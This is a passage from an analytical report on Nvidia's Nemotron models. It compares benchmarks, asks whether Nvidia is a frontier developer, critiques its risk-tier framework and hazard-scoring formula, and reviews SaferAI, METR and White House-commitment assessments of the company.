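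| Benchmark | Task | Ultra | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Working through a computer's command line | 56.4 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 49.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 71.9 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | The same in several programming languages | 67.7 | 73.8 | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| TauBench V3 | Customer service with software tools | 70.9 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
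| GDPVal | Professional office work | 46.7 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 34.6 |
| ProfBench (Search) | Expert questions with web search | 56.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| PinchBench | Running a software agent | 90.0 | 81.2 | 90.2 | 86.6 |
| IOI 2025 | Competitive programming | 95.0 | 76.1 | 97.5 | 73.6 |

Ultra ties for first on one of the eight tests and leads none outright. It is usually close to the best, and Nvidia fairly describes its accuracy as on par with the others. Its main advantage is speed. By Nvidia's measurements, it produces text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 on the same hardware. The comparison includes no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

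These are also Nvidia's own measurements. Nvidia cautions in *LLM Info* that publishing its test recipes makes the results reproducible but not independent. The headline results on that page include only one score from an outside index of general ability, a 52 on version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and it measures the much smaller Nano, not Ultra. An outside review, *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls Ultra one of the best models from an American developer and one of the most open from anyone, but judges that its performance is "not in the top tier".

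So Ultra does not exceed the most advanced models and probably doesn't match them. It is close to the leading open-weight models of its release date, which is a lower standard.

### The case for treating Nvidia as a frontier developer

Nvidia uses the word "frontier" for its own models. Its model card calls Ultra "frontier-scale" and recommends it for "frontier reasoning", and *LLM Info* describes a "frontier-class" model that plans work for smaller ones. Nvidia announced its coalition with other AI companies as an effort to advance "frontier open models", and it has signed the White House accord for frontier developers. As far as is known, it has not withdrawn the 2025 statement that it has no frontier model under development. That statement is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's other uses of the word unless "frontier" means different things in marketing and in risk management.

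Computing power may also understate what Ultra can do. Nvidia lists Gemini 3 and GPT-5 as sources of the data it used to train the model to search, and GPT-5.5 as the source of some of its math data. Training on the outputs of stronger models can give a model some of their ability with a fraction of the computing power, and the computing power that OpenAI and Google used to train those models does not count towards Nvidia's total.

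Nvidia's models are also widely used. The company reported more than 50 million downloads of Nemotron models in the year to April 2026, and 52 million requests to Ultra on its own servers in one 30-day period that summer. Graders have also treated makers of comparable models as frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute's index includes Z.ai and Alibaba, although its rule about regions helped them qualify.

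### The case against

Frontier rules exist because the most capable models may introduce new dangers. Based on the evidence above, Ultra introduces few such dangers. Open-weight models of about the same ability, such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, were already available to download, so Ultra's release probably added little to what a malicious user could do. Its speed might matter to someone who wants to run many agents at once, but speed isn't part of the legal definitions.

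Nvidia's commercial argument for Nemotron is consistent with its denial. Nvidia says in *LLM Info* that its case is economic and that it does not claim to top a leaderboard. It argues that most of an agent's work is routine, so a fast, cheap model saves money even if others are more capable. On this account, "frontier" is a sales term, and a company's advertising should not create legal duties for it. A looser definition would also cover many other developers of mid-sized open models, some with far less money than Nvidia to spend on compliance.

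For Ultra, the argument against counting Nvidia as a frontier developer is stronger. The argument for counting it is more persuasive as a reason to ask more of the company. Nvidia could replace its definition of frontier AI with the "match or exceed" wording it accepted at Seoul. It could also publish Ultra's total training compute, which would take very little effort and would show whether the model crosses the EU's compute threshold.

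Nvidia's next generation of models could also change the answer in the United States. A model with four times Ultra's active parameters, pre-trained on four times as many tokens, would take about 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed California's threshold before any reinforcement learning. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even before release. Nvidia has the chips and money to do this and is already preparing Nemotron 4 with its coalition partners.

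## How does Nvidia's frontier risk document compare with other companies' safety frameworks?

Nvidia will have to follow *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, the framework it published after joining the Seoul commitments, if it trains a model that it accepts is a frontier model. Most other companies' frameworks name dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and set out what the company will do if tests show that it can. Nvidia instead extended its ordinary procedure for assessing products, which also covers shop cameras and the software in self-driving cars. The procedure is orderly, but Nvidia does not state how dangerous a model would have to be before it held the model back. The non-profit SaferAI gave the framework 16%, slightly below the median for twelve companies.

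### Five tiers of model risk

Simkin and colleagues describe a quick assessment at the design stage and a detailed one during development. In the quick assessment, Nvidia assigns each model a model risk (MR) tier from MR1 to MR5 based on its intended use, its abilities and how independently it acts. Nvidia gives the attributes in the table as examples, not as a complete list.

| Tier | Intended use | Abilities | Independence | What Nvidia requires |
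|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no particular industry | Object detection, recommendations, translation | Only answers requests | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, farming | Text generation, image or speech synthesis | Agent with fixed behaviour | Same as MR1 |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Agent with variable behaviour | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
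| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct abilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment and approval by the head of the business unit |
| MR5 | None given | Many undefined abilities | Autonomous agent that needs no approval from its user | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

Nvidia assigns a model's tier by its highest result on any of the three criteria. Software that counts stock on shop shelves and only reports what it sees belongs in MR1. Software that recognises surgical instruments does much the same technical job, but it belongs in MR3 because hospitals use it. If the shop software acted as an agent without asking for approval, it would move to MR5, alongside frontier models.

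Better safeguards do not lower a model's tier. Simkin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's vision software, which stays in MR3 even if it never makes a mistake. Restricting what people can use a model for does lower the tier. Nvidia can move a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it under defined conditions and then using technical means to confine it to those conditions. This is feasible for a model built into a product or running on Nvidia's servers but not for a downloaded model, so a general-purpose open-weight model that starts in MR5 ought to stay there.

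For a language model, the choice between the top two tiers depends on whether its many abilities count as "distinct" or "undefined". The head of a business unit can approve a model with distinct abilities, but one with undefined abilities must go to the independent committee. Simkin and colleagues offer no test for telling the two apart. This matters because the head of a business unit presumably has more to gain from a release than the committee does.

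### How Nvidia scores a hazard

Nvidia requires the detailed assessment for MR4 and MR5 models and may recommend or require parts of it for others. Engineers describe the product and its intended conditions of use, list what could go wrong, score each hazard, choose safeguards and then score the remaining risk. They repeat the process if, for example, the product changes significantly or a serious hazard occurs. To find hazards, they consult a company repository that draws on public databases of AI incidents. They are also expected to stress-test frontier models against extreme scenarios, because nobody can list all of such a model's dangers in advance.

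The score is a product of three terms:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
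| Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The worst possible hazard scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64, and the mildest scores 1.

Suppose a company uses one of Nvidia's language models as a help-desk assistant, and its engineers worry that users will trick the assistant into writing fraudulent emails. They might rate the probability medium (3), the effects intermittent (1) and rapid (1), and the misuse hard to detect (1) and evenly spread (1). The score is 3 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 12. Filtering requests might then reduce the probability to low (2), and better logging might make misuse easy to detect (0.5). The remaining risk would be 2 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 1) = 6.

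The formula has a serious gap because none of its terms measures how many people a hazard would hurt or how badly. Nvidia labels the second term "severity", but it covers only how long the harm lasts and how quickly it starts. A model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, with a very low probability (1) and the worst value on every other factor, scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A chatbot that often gives the wrong date scores 4 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 25, because the probability is high (4) and the mistake is transient (0.5), instantaneous (2), easy to detect (0.5) and random (2).

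Simkin and colleagues say that the exact numbers matter less than comparisons between models and between types of risk, but the formula gets one such comparison wrong by ranking the wrong date above the catastrophe. The tiers partly make up for this, since a frontier model has to go to the committee whatever its hazards score. The committee would still receive a document that could rank a rare disaster below a common nuisance.

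### Nvidia's own example

The framework includes one completed template, for a model that somebody prompts into producing disinformation. The initial risk score is 49, and it falls to 5 after Nvidia adds three safeguards: blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast users can send requests, and putting a hidden watermark in the output.

However, 49 is not a possible score. Each bracket in the formula can only add up to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, and the three highest possible scores are 64, 48 and 40. The figure may be a mistake for 48 or an example that nobody calculated. The error is minor, but it is in the only worked score Nvidia gives, which suggests that nobody checked the template against the formula.

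The three safeguards can lower the scores for frequency, speed of onset and detectability, but not those for duration and predictability. The remaining risk can fall from 48 to 5 only if blocking toxic prompts reduces the frequency from the top of the scale to the bottom. If the filter reduced it only to "low", the best achievable score would be 7.5. Nvidia gives no test results to show which is realistic.

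The template also assumes that Nvidia, or a customer who cooperates, is running the model. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the prompt filter, send requests as fast as their hardware allows and probably remove the watermark, so the risk from their use stays close to its initial level. Simkin and colleagues do not work through an example of a downloaded model.

They also don't show whether 49 was too high or 5 was low enough. Nvidia sets no score above which it would refuse to release a model.

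### SaferAI's ratings

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. SaferAI released the study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The study describes all twelve companies as frontier developers, although Nvidia says it has no frontier model in development.

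They used 65 weighted criteria in four parts, each worth a quarter of the total.

- Risk identification: whether the company covers the well-known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: whether it states how much risk it will accept, and turns that into measurable warning signs and matching safeguards.
- Risk treatment: what safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work.
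- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them and what the company tells outsiders.

For each criterion, a framework gets 0% if the company does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate, 75% for good, 90% for excellent and 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, two more reviewed it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

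The table gives the results as percentages. The last column shows how many of nine common elements METR found in each framework in its separate, ungraded comparison.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Common elements (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 9 |
| G42 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 9 |
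| Meta | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon | 18 | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 8 |
| xAI | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 6 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 5 |
| Magic | 11 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Naver | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 5 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Median | 18 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | |

Nvidia shares eighth place with xAI, although the study's appendix gives xAI 17%, which looks like a leftover from an earlier version. xAI published the steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological weapon and put numbers on the harm it wants to prevent, but it said almost nothing about its security measures. Nvidia did better than xAI on governance, the only part in which Nvidia beat the median. Readers would learn more from Nvidia's framework than from xAI's about how staff deal with risk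 day to day, but less about which dangers worry the company.

### Nvidia's best and worst scores

Nvidia's highest score in the study was 75%, which it received for three governance criteria.

Nvidia did better than any other company on risk culture. Stelling and colleagues credited it with making risk part of the daily work of engineers and product managers, through training, safety drills and interviews in which engineering teams can raise early warnings. Nvidia tied with OpenAI on tracking risks because it has a hazard repository. It also did well on incident procedures, since its framework covers returning to an earlier version of a model, withdrawing a model and warning other developers through security bulletins.

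The score for incident procedures seems generous. Much of the passage on them in Nvidia's framework lists things that "can" reduce harm, and Stelling and colleagues generally mark companies down for noncommittal wording. Simkin and colleagues do not say who decides to withdraw a model or how quickly that person must act.

Nvidia scored 50% for its central risk function, the highest of any company, because it has teams with the authority to intervene in development schedules and product launches. However, it does not describe the teams' exact roles. Nvidia also scored 50% for its procedure for deciding on releases, while six companies scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues liked the procedure's clearly defined tiers but found less detail than in some other frameworks.

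Nvidia scored nothing for internal or external audits, or for oversight by its board or a similar body. It also has no executive risk officer and no management-level risk committee. Audits and oversight together make up 40% of the governance score, so matching the best existing practice on both would raise Nvidia's overall score by about eight points, to roughly the level of G42, the Abu Dhabi company in third place.

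Nvidia may soon have some of these arrangements anyway, because it signed the White House accord of September 2026. Other signatories made the same promises, so keeping them would raise Nvidia's score but not necessarily its rank.

Most of Nvidia's other zeros concern outside checks and the rigor of its testing. Its framework does not provide for anyone outside the company to check its tests, repeat them or confirm that its safeguards work. It also scored 0% for showing that its testers try as hard as a determined attacker would. Stelling and colleagues found no discussion, for instance, of whether Nvidia trains a model further on a harmful task before testing it, or how much computing power it uses to do so.

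The second gap matters more for Nvidia than for a company that keeps its weights private. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. A test of the model as released may therefore miss what it can do after someone else spends a few days retraining it. Nvidia promises limits on using its own tool, NeMo Customizer, to retrain frontier models, but people who have the weights can use other tools.

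Nvidia scored 3% on defining how much risk it will accept, though hardly any company did well. Meta scored highest, at 22%, for naming specific catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent.

Nvidia received several middling scores because its document does not connect its parts to one another. Stelling and colleagues gave it 25% for defining its safeguards against misuse. It names many particular tools, including filters for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), but does not link any of them to a level of danger. They gave the hazard formula 50% for ranking risks by likelihood and severity and called it sophisticated, but they saw no connection between the formula and any description of how a disaster might unfold. They did not comment on the formula's lack of a term for the size of the harm.

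### What METR found

METR's comparison is a rough check on SaferAI's judgments. METR looked for nine elements that frameworks tend to share and found five in Nvidia's: security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting development, accountability, and a plan for updating the policy. Six companies had all nine. Only Cohere had fewer than Nvidia, and Naver had the same number.

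Nvidia's framework lacked capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, testing methods that bring out a model's full abilities, and a schedule for tests. The most important omission is capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability that trigger stronger protection. Nine of the twelve companies had some. Amazon's threshold for biological and similar weapons, for example, is reached when a model would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use one. xAI requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

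Nvidia names tests for its models but does not say which results would make it act. The Seoul commitments call for such thresholds, so Nvidia has left part of its own pledge unfulfilled, if the pledge applies to it at all. Simkin and colleagues list public benchmarks for false statements, bias and hazardous knowledge, but concede that few benchmarks measure frontier risks directly. They suggest adapting others, such as turning a test of ordinary programming into one for malicious code. They also specify a confidence level for the results, which is 50% during development and 95% to 99% for the figures in a model card.

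METR's finding that Nvidia has conditions for halting development is harder to accept. In the closest passage of its framework, Nvidia promises "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't explain what would make a pause necessary. Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia no more than 25% for its policy on halting. Four companies received 50%, including Meta, which says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk.

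METR also noticed that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields, while the other companies concentrate on catastrophes. For frontier models, Nvidia lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Discrimination rarely appears in these frameworks, although people are more likely to encounter it than a biological attack. Nvidia does not list AI that speeds up AI research, which METR counts among the three most common concerns, or AI that escapes human control. It partly accounts for loss of control by treating autonomy as a reason to put a model in a higher tier.

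### How much weight can the scores bear?

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. In 2024 SaferAI also considered model cards and research papers, but the team stopped because companies publish very different amounts and a paper may describe a one-off experiment. Companies may not do what they plan. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share test results. They also note that they score whether a company has committed to a process, and that the process itself may be poor.

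The choice of evidence affects the rankings. In this study Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a company's conduct more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A broader study that credited Nvidia for the safety tools it gives away might reach a quite different result.

The standard is also very demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51%. Stelling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so developers cannot count on learning from accidents as airlines did. That is a good reason to aim high, but 16% should not be read as a failing mark,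 and the gaps between companies are more informative.

Small differences in score mean very little. Nvidia, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all scored between 16% and 18%, and the scoring involves enough judgment that their order could easily change. Anthropic and OpenAI scored about twice as high as Nvidia, a gap that is much harder to attribute to judgment. G42's score also warrants caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as the study discloses.

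The study's section on Nvidia contains a few mistakes. Stelling and colleagues justify Nvidia's 50% score for defining its security measures partly with phrases such as "extreme isolation of weight storage", which do not appear in the August 2025 version of Nvidia's framework, though they may have used a different version. They also write that Nvidia deserves partial credit for how often it tests models, but score it 0%. Their summary lists a robust method of risk modelling among Nvidia's strengths and a lack of risk modelling among its weaknesses. None of this changes the result much. For example, lowering the security score to 25% would reduce Nvidia's total by less than one point.

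Simkin and colleagues cite SaferAI's 2024 rating method for the five-step scale behind the tiers and for the stress tests. They cite an early edition of METR's comparison when they promise to restrict access to the weights of a model that shows frontier abilities. SaferAI has since replaced the 2024 method with the 65 criteria, so Nvidia's citations did little to raise its score.

Simkin and colleagues defend the loose parts of their approach by arguing that a company with so many kinds of model cannot prescribe a fixed set of safeguards for all of them, and that oversight should instead increase with risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible frameworks may suit a company that is still working out its internal practice, but they object that outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise that leaves everything to its discretion. That objection is hard for Nvidia to avoid because the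 companies at Seoul promised governments and the public a framework.

Capability thresholds are the part of a framework that a company can write before it has the models they apply to, and nine companies, including Magic, a small developer of coding models, have published wording that Nvidia could adapt. This weakens Nvidia's better excuse, which is that it was writing rules for models it did not yet have. The excuse has some support, since Cohere and Naver are not at the frontier either and scored even lower.

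## Did Nvidia keep its 2023 promises to the White House?

Nvidia kept about half of its 2023 promises, as far as outsiders could tell at the end of 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 pass-or-fail items and found public evidence that Nvidia had met 15. Nvidia did well on documenting its main language model, but the researchers found no public evidence that the company protected unreleased model weights or rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws. Nvidia passed four of the 15 items by default because that model doesn't produce sound or images.

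### Which models the promises cover

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others released by then. When Nvidia's group signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

That wording covers any model that improves on Nvidia's own best model of September 2023, even if it is far behind OpenAI's, so having no frontier model would not exempt Nvidia. The companies also said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the voluntary commitments.

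### How the researchers scored the companies

The White House document is three pages long and contains no test for whether a company has kept its promises. Wang and colleagues quoted 30 phrases from it and wrote a criterion for each. A company meets a criterion only if its own publications show that it did what the phrase describes.

The researchers searched for material that companies had published by 31 December 2024, with some help from Perplexity, an AI search engine. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. For items about a particular model, they assessed the one they judged most prominent or most capable from the company's own descriptions. For Nvidia, this was Nemotron-4 340B, an open-weight language model from 2024.

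Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. About half of the final scores are passes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The actual rate is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. If Nvidia's items were as hard to judge as the other companies', the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven of its 30.

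Nvidia scored 50.0%, compared with an average of 53.3% in the body of the published paper (the abstract gives 54%). The difference amounts to one item, which is too small to be meaningful given how often the scorers disagreed. Nvidia scored above the 44.6% average of the companies that signed in September 2023. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. IBM came seventh and Nvidia eighth, level with Salesforce in the published version. Apple, which signed ten months after Nvidia, scored lowest, at 13.3%, 70 points behind OpenAI.

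### What Nvidia passed and failed

The averages in this table come from the company-by-company chart in the full version of the paper.

| Commitment | Nvidia passed | Nvidia failed | Nvidia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) | Internal testing; external testing | Covering every risk the White House listed | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | Belonging to a forum on safety standards | Sharing with companies; sharing with governments; a forum that exchanges confidential information on risks | 25% | 50% |
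| Security of model weights | None | Cybersecurity for weights; detecting insider threats; restricting access to staff who need it | 0% | 17% |
| Reports from outsiders | None | Bounties, contests or prizes; adding AI to an existing bug bounty | 0% | 34% |
| Watermarking | Audio; images; detection tools; work on shared standards | None | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | Abilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; societal risks; results of adversarial tests | Tests for severe dangers | 86% | 64% |
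| Research on societal risks | Safety research | Empowering a trust and safety team; privacy; protecting children | 25% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Research in areas such as health and climate | Training students and workers; helping citizens understand AI | 33% | 35% |

Public reporting is the only commitment that requires a company to publish its work, so the scores for it are the most reliable. Nvidia passed six of the seven items, as did Amazon, Google and IBM, and only Anthropic passed more. Nvidia earned these passes with the model cards, licence and technical report for Nemotron-4 340B. It failed the remaining item because the technical report gives no results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. IBM and Microsoft failed that item for the same reason.

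On the other commitments, some of Nvidia's fails may reflect silence rather than inaction, and the likelihood varies by item. A company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. But a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, needs publicity to work, so the lack of any trace of one at Nvidia probably means that it had none at the time. (Inflection did pass with a closed pilot scheme, but only because it had disclosed it.)

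Nvidia lost two points for a single unmet commitment on bounties. The White House text lets a company either set up a bounty, contest or prize for its AI systems or include them in an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues scored these alternatives as separate items, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each lost a point even though they had apparently kept the promise. If the two items counted as one, Nvidia would score 15 out of 29, or 51.7%.

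Companies' scores for information sharing depended largely on which groups they belonged to. All sixteen passed the item on joining a forum because they were members of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues did not accept that the consortium exchanges confidential information about risks. Most of the companies that passed the items on sharing with other companies and on joining a forum that shares risks did so as members of the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia would probably have passed both items if it had been a member, giving it a score of 17 out of 30. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the item on sharing with governments, because they had agreed to let the Institute test their models. Nvidia's contributions to a national research computing programme and its work with the US defence research agency DARPA on spotting AI-generated images did not count, since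 neither involved confidential information about the risks of its models.

Some of Nvidia's passes look generous. The criterion for external red-teaming requires an organised exercise with independent experts, and the White House text calls for a testing regime covering all major releases. Nvidia passed because it took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public contest held in 2023, the year before it released Nemotron-4 340B. It passed the item on society's greatest challenges because of partnerships in medical diagnosis and climate modelling. That criterion excludes work driven by commercial gain, but health and climate researchers are potential customers for Nvidia's chips.

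Other judgments were strict. Nvidia certifies university teachers to give its courses, but it failed the item on education because this programme was not aimed at workers or the wider public. It failed on red-teaming because it gave too little attention to cyberattacks and to biological and similar weapons. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they covered every risk on the White House's list, which includes models that copy themselves.

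The scores also can't show whether signing changed anything at Nvidia. The evidence for its internal red team, the contest and its safety research (an open-source toolkit for keeping chatbots within set limits) dates from 2023, so some of this work probably began before Nvidia signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that readers can tell what the companies would have done anyway.

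### The zero for protecting weights

The White House asked companies to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights. This promise applied to Nemotron-4 340B until Nvidia published the model. Before then, a thief could have taken the weights before Nvidia had finished its safety tests. The promise still applies to any model that Nvidia does not release.

Nvidia failed all three items for lack of disclosure. It sells security services, including tools for detecting insider threats, and has published advice on securing AI. But Wang and colleagues found no clear statement that Nvidia uses these measures on its own models, and they did not accept good general cybersecurity as a substitute for controls on the weights.

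Nvidia's practice of publishing its model weights does not fully explain its score of zero. Microsoft has also published the weights of Phi-4, its flagship in the study, but it passed two of the three items by describing its security controls and its system for approving and logging access. Meta and IBM, which also publish weights, scored zero. Meta had said that it intended to detect insider threats and restrict access, but gave no evidence that it had done so. Nvidia could probably have earned at least one point with a few paragraphs about how it stores its models before release. Wang and colleagues accept that too much detail could help an attacker, but at least one company passed each item.

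The published paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir. Sixteen companies were scored on three items each, making 48 scores. The chart in the full version shows eight passes, or 16.7%, with none for Palantir, but Palantir's detailed scores give it all three passes by default. Adding those makes 11 passes, or 22.9%, matching the figure in the results. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so this is an inference.

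The 17% figure better reflects what companies showed, because Palantir's extra passes are not based on anything it did. It is also the only figure consistent with the paper's statements that eleven companies scored zero and that none received full marks. Nvidia scores zero either way. However, if a company with no weights to protect passes automatically, it is odd that a company that has published its flagship model's weights fails unless it describes how it protects its other models' weights.

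### The full marks for watermarking

Nvidia scored 100% for watermarking by default, so the score isn't evidence that it labels AI-generated content. A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies content as AI-generated, and the White House asked for watermarks or similar labels only on sound and images. The researchers gave Nvidia all four points because Nemotron-4 340B produces text. Their reasoning is correct for that model.

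The default might not be correct for the whole company, because it depends only on the flagship model, while the written criterion covers audio or images made by any of a company's publicly available models. Nvidia's own risk framework lists image and speech synthesis among the abilities it assesses, so the company evidently expects to deal with such models. If a public Nvidia model that generates speech or images had counted, Nvidia would have had to show that it labels the output. The study therefore offers no evidence either way on whether Nvidia keeps this promise.

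Fourteen of the sixteen companies received full marks for watermarking. By the published paper's count, eight of the sixteen make audio or image models. Six of those earned full marks through their work, and two, Apple and Stability AI, fell short. The other eight companies, including Nvidia, received full marks by default because they were not counted as making such models.

### Nvidia's score without the doubtful items

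It is fairer to leave out of the total any items that don't apply to a company. The table below shows averages recalculated from the chart in the full version. The overall average in that chart is 52.3%, a point lower than in the published text.

| Items counted | Nvidia's passes | Nvidia's score | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 of 30 | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| Without weight security | 15 of 27 | 55.6% | 56.3% |
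| Without watermarking | 11 of 26 | 42.3% | 46.2% |
| Without either | 11 of 23 | 47.8% | 50.0% |

Nvidia ranks eighth in all four rows, between IBM and Salesforce. Its score moves by up to eight points, but other companies' scores move with it. The two oddities in the scoring roughly cancel out for Nvidia, and neither changes the study's general finding that it was a middling performer among the signatories.

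The last row is probably the best single comparison of Nvidia with the other companies, although it leaves out Nvidia's promise to protect model weights before release. Of the remaining 23 items, OpenAI passed 19, Anthropic and Google 18 each, and Nvidia 11.

### Promises matched to a company's role

All sixteen signatories made essentially the same promises, although the group included model developers, a data-labelling company, software firms and a chip designer. Wang and colleagues doubt that one list can suit them all. They recommend that governments write commitments either for each company or for one layer of the supply chain, and name the companies in that layer. They cite the promise to secure model weights as a bad fit for companies that mostly don't develop models. They prefer the design of the White House's 2024 commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, in which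 Meta and Microsoft have different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

Unlike the example of a bad fit, Nvidia does train models. Its difficulty is that it works at several levels at once, and Wang and colleagues suggest individually tailored commitments for such companies. For Nvidia, this could mean one set of duties for Nemotron and another for its chips. None of the 30 items concerns chips, so even a perfect score would not have shown the White House how Nvidia runs its main business.

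Letting each company negotiate its own list of promises could allow it to drop inconvenient ones and would make companies harder to compare. Tailoring could also reward companies for the wrong reasons, as the default passes did when a rough attempt to allow for companies' different roles ended up rewarding some for having nothing to watermark. Tailored promises would need a rule for leaving out items that don't apply and clear wording about when they do. For example, Nvidia would still have to protect unreleased weights, but not published ones.

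Wang and colleagues also want commitments to state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and to require regular public reports. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. They name seven other signatories that have published or discussed their own record, including Salesforce from Nvidia's group but not Nvidia itself. Publishing such an account would not guarantee Nvidia a higher score, since the researchers rejected some of Meta's and Salesforce's claims, but it would make Nvidia's silence easier to interpret.

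### Nvidia's failed items since 2024

Nvidia published its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* after the cut-off. The framework might now earn Nvidia the point for trust and safety teams, because it gives the company's risk teams a say in launches. Google earned that point by building safety assessments into its process for launching models. But the criterion also requires a company to name a trust and safety team, so a strict scorer could still refuse Nvidia the point.

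The framework would probably help less with the other items Nvidia failed. It promises to restrict access to weights only for models with frontier abilities, and Meta's statement of intent earned no credit in 2024. Its list of frontier risks omits loss of human control, and Microsoft failed the item on coverage because its testing tools omitted autonomy and self-replication. The item on severe dangers requires test results, so a plan to test would not meet it.

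The accord that Nvidia signed in September 2026 could make more difference. Its monitoring duties cover the areas where Nvidia's testing fell short, and its signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. If Nvidia takes part in the Forum's private exchanges, it should meet both sharing items that other companies met through membership. Those items and the trust and safety item would bring Nvidia's score to 18 out of 30 (60%), below the 66.7% that Amazon and Meta had in 2024.

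The accord's terms on controls and audits do not cover bug bounties, privacy, child protection or public education, which account for six of Nvidia's 15 fails. Nvidia could set up a bug bounty on its own by paying outsiders who find dangerous flaws in Nemotron and publishing the rules. A bounty would be especially useful for an open-weight model, because anyone can study it closely and Nvidia learns what they find only if they report it.

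## How open are Nvidia's models, by the measures made for open releases?

Nvidia does much better on openness than on safety frameworks or its White House promises. Recent Nemotron models score 83 out of 100 on the Openness Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and in mid-November 2026 no model scored above 89. A Dutch university's index ranks an older Nvidia model about a third of the way down, partly because Nvidia built it on a Meta model and the assessors could not find documentation of the Meta model's training data. Neither index's score includes testing for dangerous abilities, so a company can score well on openness while doing little safety work.

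### What an openness measure covers

Openness measures cover more than a model's weights because someone with only the weights cannot see what the model learned from or train it again from scratch. Outsiders need the training data to check it for bias, copyrighted text or leaked exam questions, the code to repeat the training, and the documentation to understand why the developer made particular choices. The licence determines what people may legally do with each part, and a developer can release the weights freely while restricting the data.

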